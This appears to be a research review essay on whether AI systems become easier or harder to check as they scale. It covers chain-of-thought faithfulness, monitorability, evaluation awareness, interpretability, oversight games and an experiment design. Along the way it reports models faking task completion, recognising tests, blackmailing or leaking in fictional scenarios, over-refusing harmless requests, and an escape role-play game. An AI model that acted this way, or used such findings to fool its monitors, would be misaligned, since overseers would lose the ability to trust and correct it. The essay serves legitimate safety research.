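The puzzle has four numbered boxes that hold the letters A to D. The prompt lists between 2 and 24 swaps, and the model writes the contents of all four boxes after each one. Suppose the boxes start as A, B, C, D, and the instructions are to swap boxes 1 and 2, then boxes 2 and 3. The correct states are B, A, C, D and then B, C, A, D. Xin replaces the first correct state with a wrong but possible one, such as D, A, C, B, and lets the model continue. A model that works from the written state will write D, C, A, B next. A model that has kept track of the boxes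 internally could ignore the edit and write B, C, A, D.

A run counts as following the edit only if the remaining steps and the final answer all match the false state. The table gives results for Qwen3, which Xin tested before (the "base" models) and after post-training.

| Parameters | Base model followed the edit | Post-trained model followed the edit | Same, where its own earlier steps had been right | Post-trained model solved two-swap puzzles without writing steps |
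|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16% | 18% | 44% | 9% |
| 1.7 billion | 38% | 85% | 86% | 23% |
| 4 billion | 93% | 91% | 91% | 46% |
| 8 billion | 93% | 94% | 94% | 45% |
| 14 billion | 97% | 100% | 100% | 58% |

The rate also rose with size in two other families, from 27 to 98 per cent in Gemma 3 and from 7 to 73 per cent in Llama 3. The study comes closer than most to isolating the effect of scale, because Alibaba trained every Qwen3 model on the same amount of text, and the base and post-trained versions differed by no more than three percentage points from 4 billion parameters upward. The difference was large at 1.7 billion because the post-trained version was also much better at the puzzle.

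Skill at the puzzle also explains most of the rise with size. Across all 25 models, the rate of following the edit had a correlation of 0.99 with the rate of getting the steps right. A model that can't track boxes will also fail to follow an edit. Xin therefore looked separately at puzzles where the model's own steps were right up to the edit. On those puzzles, the rate of following the edit still rose with size among the 12 models that were reasonably good at the task.

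But that check covers only the steps before the edit, and to follow an edit a model must also carry out every later swap correctly. Small models mostly failed at those later swaps. The smallest base model returned to the true states in only 4 per cent of runs, while in 77 per cent it wrote some other wrong sequence. It was making mistakes, not ignoring the written steps in favour of a private calculation.

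The firmer finding is that models of every size very rarely bypassed what they had written. No model with a full breakdown of results returned to the true states in more than 6 per cent of runs. Without written steps, the capable models solved 4.1 per cent of puzzles with four or more swaps, about the same as the 4.2 per cent expected from guessing among the 24 possible arrangements. Models up to 14 billion parameters therefore relied on their written steps to solve the puzzles. The largest models scored so close to 100 per cent that the test can't show what would happen beyond that size. Xin also switched off Qwen3's long-reasoning mode, so the results don't cover it.

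### Why an earlier study found the reverse

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. They tested Anthropic models with up to 175 billion parameters. With the largest model, they cut chains of thought short, inserted mistakes, reworded the text or replaced it with dots. The effect on the model's answers depended heavily on the task. Cutting the reasoning short changed the answer more than 60 per cent of the time on algebra word problems and less than 10 per cent on school science questions.

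To compare model sizes, Lanham and colleagues used a measure that takes less compute: how often a model's answer changes when it reasons in writing first. On seven of eight tasks, the answer changed more often for a 13-billion-parameter model than for the largest one. On addition problems, it changed less often as models grew and as the sums got easier. They concluded that larger, more capable models produce less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

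An unchanged answer is weak evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because it shows only that the model did not need the steps it wrote. A large model can add 264 and 964 without writing anything, so it gives the same answer with or without written steps, and those steps may still describe a correct method.

Comparing a model's answers with and without reasoning can also mislead about small models. Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, repeated the comparison on three open model families and noticed that weak models often favour one letter in multiple-choice questions. A model that always picks "A" gives the same answer with and without reasoning, so it looks unfaithful. Bentham and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the share of unchanged answers by how often the model picks the same letter when the options are shuffled.

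On the corrected measure, small models looked much less unfaithful, but the Llama 2 models still scored worse as they grew from 7 to 70 billion parameters. The corrected score also tracked accuracy closely (*R*² = 0.74), so Bentham and colleagues doubted that it measures faithfulness. Their doubt is reasonable, because knowledge alone raises the score. On questions with four options, a model that always answers "A" scores 1, while a model that knows every answer scores about 4, since shuffling leaves the right answer under the same letter only a quarter of the time.

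Xin attributes the conflict to differences in how hard the studies' tasks were for the models. A model that can solve a problem internally doesn't need its written steps, and larger models can solve more problems this way. If a problem needs more steps than the model can take internally, the model has to write them down and use them. The last column of the table shows this limit moving. The largest Qwen3 model solved 58 per cent of two-swap puzzles without writing anything, so Xin expects reliance on short chains to fall eventually. This explanation fits both sets of results, but nobody has yet observed reliance on written steps rise and then fall on the same task as models in one family get larger.

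Another 2026 study that Xin discusses found that larger models recover better from errors inserted into mathematical reasoning. That is compatible with her result, because an arithmetic slip usually contradicts numbers still in the question, so a capable model can redo the calculation. But a model could correct a false arrangement of boxes only by redoing every earlier swap without writing it down.

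The agent's reasoning is likely to give the lender good evidence about a long calculation, such as averaging an applicant's income across twelve irregular payslips. It is weaker evidence about anything the agent could take into account without working through steps, such as the applicant's district.

### Can a monitor read the reasoning?

A model may use its written steps and still leave out something that influenced it. Anthropic tested for this by giving models hints about the answers to questions and checking whether their reasoning mentioned the hints. According to Xin, one 2026 study of twelve open-weight models found that training method and model family were better predictors than size of whether models acknowledged such influences, and another found that larger models were no more faithful without special training.

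In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues ask the more practical question of whether a second model can predict a stated property of the first model's behaviour by reading its reasoning. They score this monitor by multiplying the share of cases with that property that it catches by the share of other cases that it correctly clears. Suppose a monitor reads the loan agent's reasoning for signs that an applicant's district affected the decision. If it catches 80 per cent of the affected decisions and clears 90 per cent of the rest, it scores 0.72, compared with 0.25 for flipping a coin.

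In nearly every setting that the OpenAI team studied, monitors did much better when they could read the reasoning than when they saw only actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. The exceptions fit Xin's explanation. In one test, a model's tools failed and it could pretend to have finished the task. Such a lie takes little thought, and the monitors sometimes missed it.

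OpenAI trained a series of models over a hundredfold range of training compute, then gave them all the same reinforcement learning. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (OpenAI, 2025) compares them at equal capability. A small model that reasons at length can nearly match a large one that reasons briefly, and it is easier to monitor. This is probably because a larger network does more calculation for each word it writes, so it can do more of the work without writing it down. OpenAI calls the small model's extra inference compute, or its slight loss of capability, a "monitorability tax".

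This result is among the most useful for the lender because it separates two ways of using compute. At a given level of performance, a model seems to be harder to monitor when the extra compute goes into a larger network and easier when it goes into longer reasoning. The evidence isn't strong, since OpenAI trained each model only once and the medium-sized model's results were far from the trend.

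Reinforcement learning, which now takes a large share of training compute, had less effect on monitorability. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's large training runs, for o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max. Monitorability rose at first and then stayed roughly level, apart from a marked drop midway through the Codex run. Two runs are too few to settle the matter, and OpenAI later found Astra less monitorable than its predecessor.

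Other results are also mixed. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) tracked small models through reinforcement learning and found only a weak and variable link between capability and monitorability. In one model, the two rose together on mathematics but often moved in opposite directions on other tasks. Xin also cites MonitorBench, a 2026 benchmark on which more capable models tended to be less monitorable. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained to reason by reinforcement learning are generally more faithful than models without that training, though still not reliably so.

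Outsiders may not be able to see a model's reasoning. Guan and colleagues had to leave out Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models because their interfaces provide only a summary of it. A lender that buys one of those models can't repeat the test, but it could with an open-weight model, since Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later released most of their datasets and the code for their score.

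### How much a model can do without writing

If Xin is right, the usefulness of written reasoning depends on how much a model can work out without writing it down. Ward, Gould and Woodruff measured this in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* for 14 models, from GPT-2 (2019) to GPT-5.5 (2026). They had the models answer questions from 43 benchmarks without written reasoning, then estimated how long a person would need for questions that each model gets right half the time.

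Without writing out its reasoning, GPT-5.5 could do tasks that take people about three minutes. That length had doubled roughly every 373 days, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 167 to 691 days. If a loan file takes a reviewer twenty minutes, models would need 2.7 more doublings to handle it this way. At that rate, they would get there about 1,000 days after GPT-5.5, though the interval allows anything from about fifteen months to more than five years. Ward and colleagues had a Claude model estimate many of the human times, and they regard their result as a lower bound because models aren't used to answering without written reasoning.

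The tasks that models can do with written reasoning have been getting longer about twice as fast as those they can do without it, so models may keep relying on written steps for the hardest work for some time. But many judgements that matter to an auditor are much shorter. Ward and colleagues suggest that three minutes might be enough for a model to decide whether to comply with an instruction or whether a situation looks like a test.

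### Recognising a test

Bounds on a model's failure rate are harder to defend if the model can tell a test from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su et al., 2025) reports that the internal signs of this ability grow with model size as a power law.

They looked for those signs with a probe, a simple calculation on a network's activations. Activations are the numbers each layer produces as it processes a prompt. They took 203 prompts in two versions, one suggesting a test and the other ordinary use. For each layer, they averaged the activations over each version and subtracted one average from the other. The difference is a direction along which the two kinds of prompt tend to separate.

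Chaudhary and colleagues then measured how far the activations from 400 other prompts lay along that direction. If the probe works, most test prompts score on one side and most ordinary prompts on the other. The usual summary is the AUROC, the chance that a random prompt of one kind scores higher than a random prompt of the other. It is 0.5 for a useless probe and 1 for a perfect one. They took the AUROC from each model's best layer and plotted its distance from 0.5 against the model's number of parameters.

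The paper reports 15 models, from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but lists only ten outside the Qwen family. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen 2.5 out of the main analysis because its results were unusual and Qwen models had reportedly seen some benchmarks in training. An appendix shows that Qwen did not follow the trend. The law is much weaker if it holds across model families only when Qwen is excluded.

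*Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) added Qwen 2.5 back and tested six sizes of it, along with three of Gemma 2 and two of Llama 3.2, on the same two sets of prompts. It also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test, a question that guessing would answer correctly half the time.

| Model | Best probe score (AUROC) | Position of the best layer (0 = start, 1 = end) | Right when asked directly |
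|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.71 | 0.33 | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.79 | 0.96 | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.79 | 0.97 | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.69 | 0.56 | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.75 | 0.02 | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.73 | 0.03 | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.76 | 0.89 | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.66 | 0.98 | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.59 | 0.30 | 50.7% |

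The Qwen scores rise, fall and partly recover, while the Gemma scores fall steadily. With 200 prompts of each kind, each score has a sampling error of roughly 0.03. Qwen's drop from 0.79 to 0.69 is therefore probably real, but sampling error could explain the difference between its two largest models. The smallest Llama model had the highest score, 0.87, but did no better than chance when asked directly.

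Manek attributes the disagreement mainly to sampling. With one or two sizes per family, a line fitted to all the models can rise even if no single family follows that trend. This criticism is fair for most of the earlier data, which had two sizes of Phi-3, two of Llama 3.1 and one of GPT-OSS. It doesn't apply to Gemma, since Chaudhary and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3. The disagreement there may come from differences between Gemma 2 and Gemma 3. Manek also checked for contamination by testing whether the models could complete the test prompts from memory and whether the prompts were unusually familiar to them, and saw no sign of either.

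Choosing the best layer could also produce an upward trend. Both studies picked the layer using the same 400 prompts they used to score it. Larger models usually have more layers, and the best of eighty noisy scores tends to be higher than the best of twenty, even if no layer carries a stronger signal. Picking the layer on one set of prompts and scoring it on another would remove this advantage.

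Even a perfect probe would show only that the activations contain information that separates the two kinds of prompt. Test questions often have a distinctive style, and a network's activations can reflect that style without it affecting the network's decisions. Neither study measured whether larger models behave differently in tests. Without an established scaling law, a lender can't infer from an agent's size how far to discount its test results. The lender can, however, make tests resemble ordinary work by feeding the agent real past applications through the software that handles new ones.

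### Explaining larger networks

Probes are a simple form of interpretability that could serve as monitors, but the best layer to probe can change with model size. In Manek's results for Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, the layer with the clearest signal moved from near the end of the network in smaller models to much nearer the start in the largest. A monitor that read the last few layers of a 3-billion-parameter model would read the wrong layers in a 14-billion-parameter one, so the checker would have to search again for each new size.

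Very few studies directly compare how well people can explain networks of different sizes. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates a neuron in a smaller model. They scored each description by how well it predicted the neuron's activity on new text. The method worked worse on larger models, possibly because their later layers are harder to describe, but scores improved when a more capable model wrote the descriptions.

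Researchers have since moved from neurons to "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons that tend to have a single meaning. They find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to reconstruct the first network's activations from a small number of features at a time. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) that larger models need larger autoencoders to be reconstructed as accurately. They trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4's activations. When they replaced those activations with the reconstructed ones, the autoencoder had missed enough that GPT-4 performed like a model trained with about a tenth of the compute.

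*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) is probably the most detailed work on a commercial model. In it, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic traced how features combine into an answer in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found, for example, that the model picks a rhyming word before it writes the line that ends with it. They got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Researchers can therefore explain some behaviour in a large model, but without a smaller model for comparison, the study doesn't show whether size made the job harder.

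Evidence from vision models suggests that size makes little difference. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel asked people to predict which images would activate a given unit in nine networks. Neither larger networks nor larger training sets made the units easier to understand. Explaining a model completely seems to take more work as the model grows, and nothing suggests that larger networks become simpler inside. This is consistent with the trouble that structureless noise caused Gross and colleagues in their proofs.

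### A weaker checker against a stronger model

If people can't interpret the network, the lender might have another model supervise the agent. A separate checker also avoids relying on the agent's own uncertainty, which Chakrabarti found to be a poor guide to follow-on errors. But if the strongest models are the ones people aren't sure they can trust, a trusted checker will often be weaker than the model it checks.

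Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, treat this as a contest and borrow the Elo ratings that chess uses. If the checker has a rating of *E*<sub>G</sub> and its opponent has *E*<sub>H</sub>, the checker wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

A checker with the same rating as its opponent wins 50 per cent of the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven. Each model also has a general rating, taken from a website where people compare chatbots' answers. Engels and colleagues assume that a model's skill at a particular game stays flat until its general ability reaches some minimum, then rises in a straight line, and levels off once the model plays as well as anyone can.

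"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" fits lines relating models' general ratings to their ratings in each of four oversight games. It uses these lines to estimate how often oversight would succeed when the general rating of the model being checked is 400 points above the checker's.

| Game | The checker's task | Side that gains more from general ability | Estimated success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
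| Mafia | Work out through discussion which player is the secret enemy | Checker | 13.5% |
| Debate | Judge which of two models is defending the true answer | Checker | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a fault hidden in a program | Opponent | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played story | Checker | 9.4% |

A judge who guesses in a debate is right half the time, so the much better figure for debate doesn't mean that oversight helps more there. At this gap, the estimated benefit of oversight is close to zero in debate and small in the others.

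The third column is more encouraging. In three of the four games, extra ability helps the checker more than its opponent, so checking gets easier if both improve at the same pace, roughly as the joint view predicts. In Backdoor Code the opponent gains more, because more capable models were more likely to write a fault that worked, not because they hid faults better. These results suggest that the size of the gap between checker and opponent matters more than their absolute level of capability. A sound proof checker does not depend on this gap.

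### Climbing in steps

One proposal for overseeing a much stronger model is to divide the capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model supervises a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model for the next step. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step.

Suppose the checker has a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent, and each extra point of general ability adds one point to both sides' skill. Against an opponent with 500 points more general ability, the checker is 300 points behind and wins 15 per cent of the time. If it instead checks a model halfway between them, which then checks the opponent, the checker at each step is only 50 points behind. Each step succeeds 43 per cent of the time, and both succeed 18 per cent of the time.

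Dividing the gap into steps helps much more when the task strongly favours the checker. With an advantage of 700 points and a gap of 1,000, checking again succeeds 15 per cent of the time in a single step, but 76 per cent of the time in six. When the checker has no advantage, dividing the gap lowers the success rate. For a gap of 400 points, the rate falls from 9 per cent in one step to 6 per cent in two.

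The success rates in the table assume the best number of steps. They are extrapolated from fitted lines, and Engels and colleagues ran only single steps, using models told to play the adversary. Role-played escapes may be weak evidence about real ones. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, but a flaw that one model passes to the next could defeat every later check. The general lesson, that a checker needs a task that gives it an advantage, doesn't depend on the exact figures.

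### Debate and weak supervision

Debate is an attempt to make strong models' answers easier to check. Two strong models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides between them, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had models debate questions about stories that the judge had not read. Weaker model judges were right 76 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent without a debate. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without one.

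Those debaters could quote from the story, so they had useful information that the judge lacked. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) found mixed results when the judge had the same information as the debaters. That may partly explain why Engels and colleagues' main debate result is so close to guessing, since it used general-knowledge questions with no hidden text. In their data, judges got better with general ability on three of four question sets and debaters got no more persuasive. A loan file resembles the favourable story case if the judge hasn't read it, because one model can point to the payslip that refutes the other.

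A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by training it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-4 on answers from a model about as capable as GPT-2, many of which were wrong. They measured how much of the gap between the weak model's score and that of GPT-4 trained on correct answers this method recovered. If those two scores are 60 and 90 per cent, and GPT-4 trained on the weak model's answers scores 75, it has recovered half the gap. On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half, and nearly 80 per cent when the training also reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered far less when the task was to predict which chatbot reply people would prefer.

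*Generalizing Trust* applied the same idea to trustworthiness. The stronger model became fairer and more robust to attacks and unfamiliar inputs when the researchers trained both models for those properties, but its privacy did not improve.

These results are about making a strong model behave well, and they don't give the weak supervisor a way to confirm that it has. Burns and colleagues knew that GPT-4 had surpassed its teacher because they had the right answers. A lender whose trusted model is weaker than its agent would see that the two disagree on some loans, but not which was right.

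### Compute for the checker

Extra inference compute helps a weak monitor. OpenAI had several models monitor GPT-5 Thinking and varied how long each monitor reasoned. Larger monitors generally did better, and monitors that reasoned did better with more time. In a separate comparison, a monitor checking o4-mini gained more from extra time when it could read o4-mini's reasoning. Asking the monitored model follow-up questions also helped, mostly because of the reasoning it wrote before replying. All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may have made OpenAI's models look easier to monitor than others.

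Compute can improve checking if someone uses it for that purpose and the model's reasoning stays readable. Whether developers will do so is a separate question. In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could supervise AI systems much smarter than themselves. The company pledged the team 20 per cent of the compute it had secured by then, to be used over four years.

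Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the promised share of compute and had repeatedly turned down requests for processors.

The pledge would have become a smaller share of OpenAI's compute even if the company had kept it, because it covered only compute secured by mid-2023. If the company's total grew fourfold a year, 20 per cent of the mid-2023 amount would be 5 per cent of the total after one year and about 0.3 per cent after three. Brockman's remark about Astra suggests that spending on safety has since risen, but outsiders can't tell from it how much went to checking.

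## What experiment on open models would tell the two views apart?

Outsiders can't see how OpenAI divides its compute between capability and checking, but they can download models whose developers have published the training data and code. With these models, a researcher can change one factor at a time, which is necessary to tell the weak forms of the two views apart.

### Why a plot of trust scores against size is not enough

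It would be easier to score many existing models on a safety benchmark and plot the scores against size. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) did roughly this in *Safetywashing* to find out whether safety benchmarks measure anything other than capability. They first needed a single number for each model's capability.

They put the results of 26 chat models on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a table *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each test. They rescaled every column to an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that tests with more spread-out scores didn't count for more. They then found the weights *w*, with squares adding up to 1, that make the models' weighted totals vary the most. These weights are the first principal component, and the capability score of model *i* is the sum of *w*<sub>*j*</sub>*B*<sub>*ij*</sub> over all tests *j*.

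Suppose there are only two tests, with a correlation of 0.8. Each test then has a weight of about 0.71, and the component captures (1 + 0.8)/2, or 90 per cent, of the variance. A model one standard deviation above average on one test and half a standard deviation above on the other scores 0.71 × 1 + 0.71 × 0.5, or about 1.06. With the twelve real tests, the component captured 70.8 per cent of the variance among chat models, so one number describes most of the differences between those models.

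Ren and colleagues then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. They did the same for training compute, which they estimated for most models as 6 × parameters × training tokens.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 | 0.82 |
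| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safety training | −0.31 | −0.15 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding power-seeking in text games | −0.50 | −0.32 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 | −0.67 |
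| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 | −0.91 |

Scores on about half of the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. A developer could therefore train a larger model, report higher scores on those benchmarks and present them as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues call this safetywashing.

But a high correlation could mean either that TruthfulQA tests general knowledge rather than truthfulness, or that truthfulness really improves as models become more capable. The second explanation fits the joint view, but the plot is consistent with both. Adjusting the scores for capability doesn't help, because if capability does improve truthfulness, the adjustment removes that effect.

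Post-training also changes how safety varies with capability. In a conference version of the paper, Ren and colleagues compared chat models with base models, which have had no post-training. More capable base models were worse at refusing direct harmful requests (correlation −0.51), but among chat models capability and refusal were almost unrelated (0.08). If the companies with the most compute also do the most safety training, the effect of that training will look like an effect of size in a plot of chat models.

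The choice of models and tests matters too. For BBQ Ambiguous, a test of social bias, the correlation with capability among chat models is −0.37 in one version of the paper and 0.29 in the other. The two versions used partly different models and capability tests. One even treats GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, as a safety benchmark, while the other uses it to help define capability.

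### What researchers have found since

Correlations found in a small sample of models can disappear in a larger one. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmarks for the safety of AI agents. Across seven models, correctly recognising harmless behaviour and refusing harmful tasks had a correlation of −0.64, suggesting a trade-off. Across 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. A quarter of the random sets of seven drawn from those 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

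They also measured how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. Among the first 21 models, more capable ones did worse (a correlation of −0.44), but the correlation shrank to −0.16 among 40 models, and it is unclear from the data whether that change is real. Within individual companies, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero. Safety differed considerably between companies for models of similar capability, which suggests that developers' choices matter a lot, although few companies had enough models to compare.

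A useless policy can also score well. For example, a loan agent that refuses everyone never approves a bad loan. One benchmark asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. Wang and colleagues calculated that a program that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.69 on the benchmark's main measure, which is higher than five of the 21 real models scored.

An agent may even look safe because it is incompetent. For example, one that can't find the payment button won't make a dangerous payment. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026) tested eight agents that operate a phone. The agents' general skill correlated at 0.91 with taking any relevant action at a risky moment, but at only 0.24 with how often those actions were safe.

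Safety also seems to have no single measure to plot. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) analysed 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. A single underlying factor explained 47 per cent of the variation and fitted badly. Three factors, labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77 per cent. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

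Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that safety benchmarks with the same stated subject often rank models quite differently. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result companies report for new models, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests.

Better benchmarks would fix some of these problems. But even a perfect safety score would measure only how trustworthy a model is, and the two views disagree about how easily an outsider can verify its trustworthiness.

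### Changing one thing at a time

The experiment needs three sets of models. The models in the first set differ only in size. Researchers train at least eight models, from roughly 0.1 to 12 billion parameters, on the same text in the same order, then give them all the same post-training examples. Larger models usually need lower learning rates, so the researchers should publish a rule for setting the rate before they start.

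In the second set, the training data changes while size and post-training stay fixed. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) did this in *Pythia*. They retrained the last 7 or 21 per cent of a model's run after making most of the pronouns in the text feminine, which reduced bias on a targeted benchmark. For the loan agent, researchers might add or remove text about lending.

The third set starts from copies of one base model and varies only the post-training. One copy learns to follow instructions, another also trains against attacks, and another learns to show where in the file it found each figure. *SwaFlow* (Oba, Mizuki and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of branching on models that generate text by removing noise. Under ordinary training, the models' ability to use a clean prompt did not improve with size. The researchers then continued training saved models with and without examples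 that begin with clean text. The added examples gave models of every size this ability, and the gains grew with size. Using a prompt is a capability, but the weak separation view predicts the same pattern for trust, with a modest effort aimed at it providing what size alone does not.

Changing one thing at a time can miss effects that depend on two things together. Larger models needed fewer examples to learn to resist attacks, so safety training may help them more. Four extra models would test this: the smallest and the largest, each with and without the safety training. Training every model several times from different random starting weights would show how much the results vary by chance.

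### Three things to measure

To measure failure rate, the researchers have each model decide generated loan files whose right answers follow from written rules, and they keep the answer key. They count wrong decisions separately from failures to decide, so that a model that can't do the task isn't mistaken for a cautious one.

The experiment measures how well early evidence predicts failures. A checker with a fixed budget tests each model and studies its weights and written reasoning. Before anyone runs the model on a set of held-out tasks, the checker states how likely the model is to fail each one. Some of these tasks are unlike anything in the earlier tests.

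The usual measure of such forecasts is the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a failure, 0 for a success). Zero is a perfect score. A checker can score better just because the model it checks fails less often. If a model fails on 5 per cent of tasks and the checker says "5 per cent" every time, the score is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. If the model fails on 1 per cent of tasks and the checker always says "1 per cent", the score is 0.0099, which looks almost five times better even though the checker still uses no information about individual tasks. Ren and colleagues found the same problem with models' confidence in their own answers. Brier scores had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy, compared with 0.20 for a measure of calibration alone.

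The researchers can correct for this by calculating

skill = 1 − (Brier score) / (*p*(1 − *p*)),

where *p* is the model's actual failure rate on the held-out tasks. A checker who only knows the average gets 0, and one who predicts every failure gets 1.

**Resources needed for a fixed guarantee.** The checker has to establish the same statement about every model with 95 per cent confidence, such as "this agent fails on at most 1 in 100 files of this kind". The researchers record how many tests, how much compute and how many hours of human work each model requires. They can also use the answer key to identify any checking method that issues false guarantees too often.

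The experiment has to hold the guarantee fixed, because a cheaper check may establish less. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that about ten well-chosen questions can estimate a model's score on several safety benchmarks, which cuts the cost by 97 to 99 per cent. This works because many other models have already answered the questions. But ten correct answers could not show that a model fails at most once in 100 tries. By the 3/*n* rule, that takes about 300 tests without a failure.

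### Equal capability and equal compute

A larger model trained on the same text is usually more capable, so the researchers also need pairs of models that differ in size but are equally capable. Checkpoints, the copies of a model that a developer saves during training, can provide such pairs, because a large model partway through its run may match a smaller one that has finished. If the large model is still harder to check, its size is a likely cause. For a similar reason, Xin compared only puzzles on which a model's own earlier steps were right.

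Comparing models at equal compute helps a buyer decide how to use a given budget. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model trained on all 300 billion tokens used about as much as the 6.9-billion model had after 61 billion tokens, or the 12-billion model after 35 billion. Models can also be compared at equal inference compute, since five runs of the 1.4-billion model take about as much as one run of the 6.9-billion model.

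Checkpoints can be misleading if the learning rate falls during training, because a half-finished run then differs from a complete shorter one. Oba and colleagues kept the rate constant after a warm-up, so each shorter run is the first part of a longer one.

### What each view predicts

| Outcome as size grows, with data and post-training fixed | Separation view | Joint view | Result that would refute a view |
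|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | No fixed direction | Falls | A rise counts against the joint view; a fall refutes neither |
| Skill of the checker's forecasts | Level or lower | Higher | Higher refutes separation; level or lower refutes joint |
| Cost of the fixed guarantee | Level or higher | Lower | Lower refutes separation; level or higher refutes joint |

Most scaling studies measure something like the first outcome, which distinguishes the two views least. To test the weak forms on the other two outcomes, the researchers should choose perhaps ten properties in advance and say how many must agree.

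The experimenters should also report human hours separately from compute. Each test of a larger model takes more compute, even if the results are easier to interpret. But a model that fails less often can pass a shorter test, which takes less compute. The comparison at equal capability helps to show how much of any saving comes from the lower failure rate.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose the researchers build three loan agents with the same training data. The first two differ only in size. The third is a copy of the second with extra post-training that teaches it to cite the line in the file that supports each figure. If the agent does this properly, a program can check the file. Otherwise, a person has to check it, which takes 20 minutes. The guarantee is at most 1 failure in 100 files, with 95 per cent confidence. All the failure rates and shares below are invented.

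| | 1 billion parameters | 12 billion | 12 billion, trained to cite figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 4 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Files tested | 1,700 | 475 | 475 |
| Failures allowed | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Files that need a person | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| Hours of human work | 57 | 95 | 16 |

With these test sizes, each agent has about a 92 per cent chance of passing. The larger agent fails one-quarter as often and needs far fewer tests, but it cites its figures less often, so the guarantee takes two-thirds more human work. If repeated runs confirmed this, the strong joint view would be false.

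The same numbers would also refute the strong separation view. Suppose the lender wants a stricter limit of 1 failure in 500. The small agent can't meet it, because it fails twice that often. The 12-billion-parameter agent, which differs only in size, can meet it with about 13,300 files and 2,700 hours of work. Compute spent on capability would then have made a certificate possible, even if it is expensive and covers only one rule.

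The third agent fits the weak separation view, because work aimed at checking cut the hours from 95 to 16. The weak joint view could still hold if most other properties took less time to check in larger models.

### How many models it takes

A rank correlation measures how steadily an outcome rises or falls with size. Five models have 5! = 120 possible orders. If size makes no difference, the chance of a perfect ranking in either direction is 2/120, or 0.017. If one neighbouring pair swaps places, the correlation drops to 0.9, and the chance of a result at least that strong is 10/120, or 0.083. So with five sizes, only a perfect ranking gives a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

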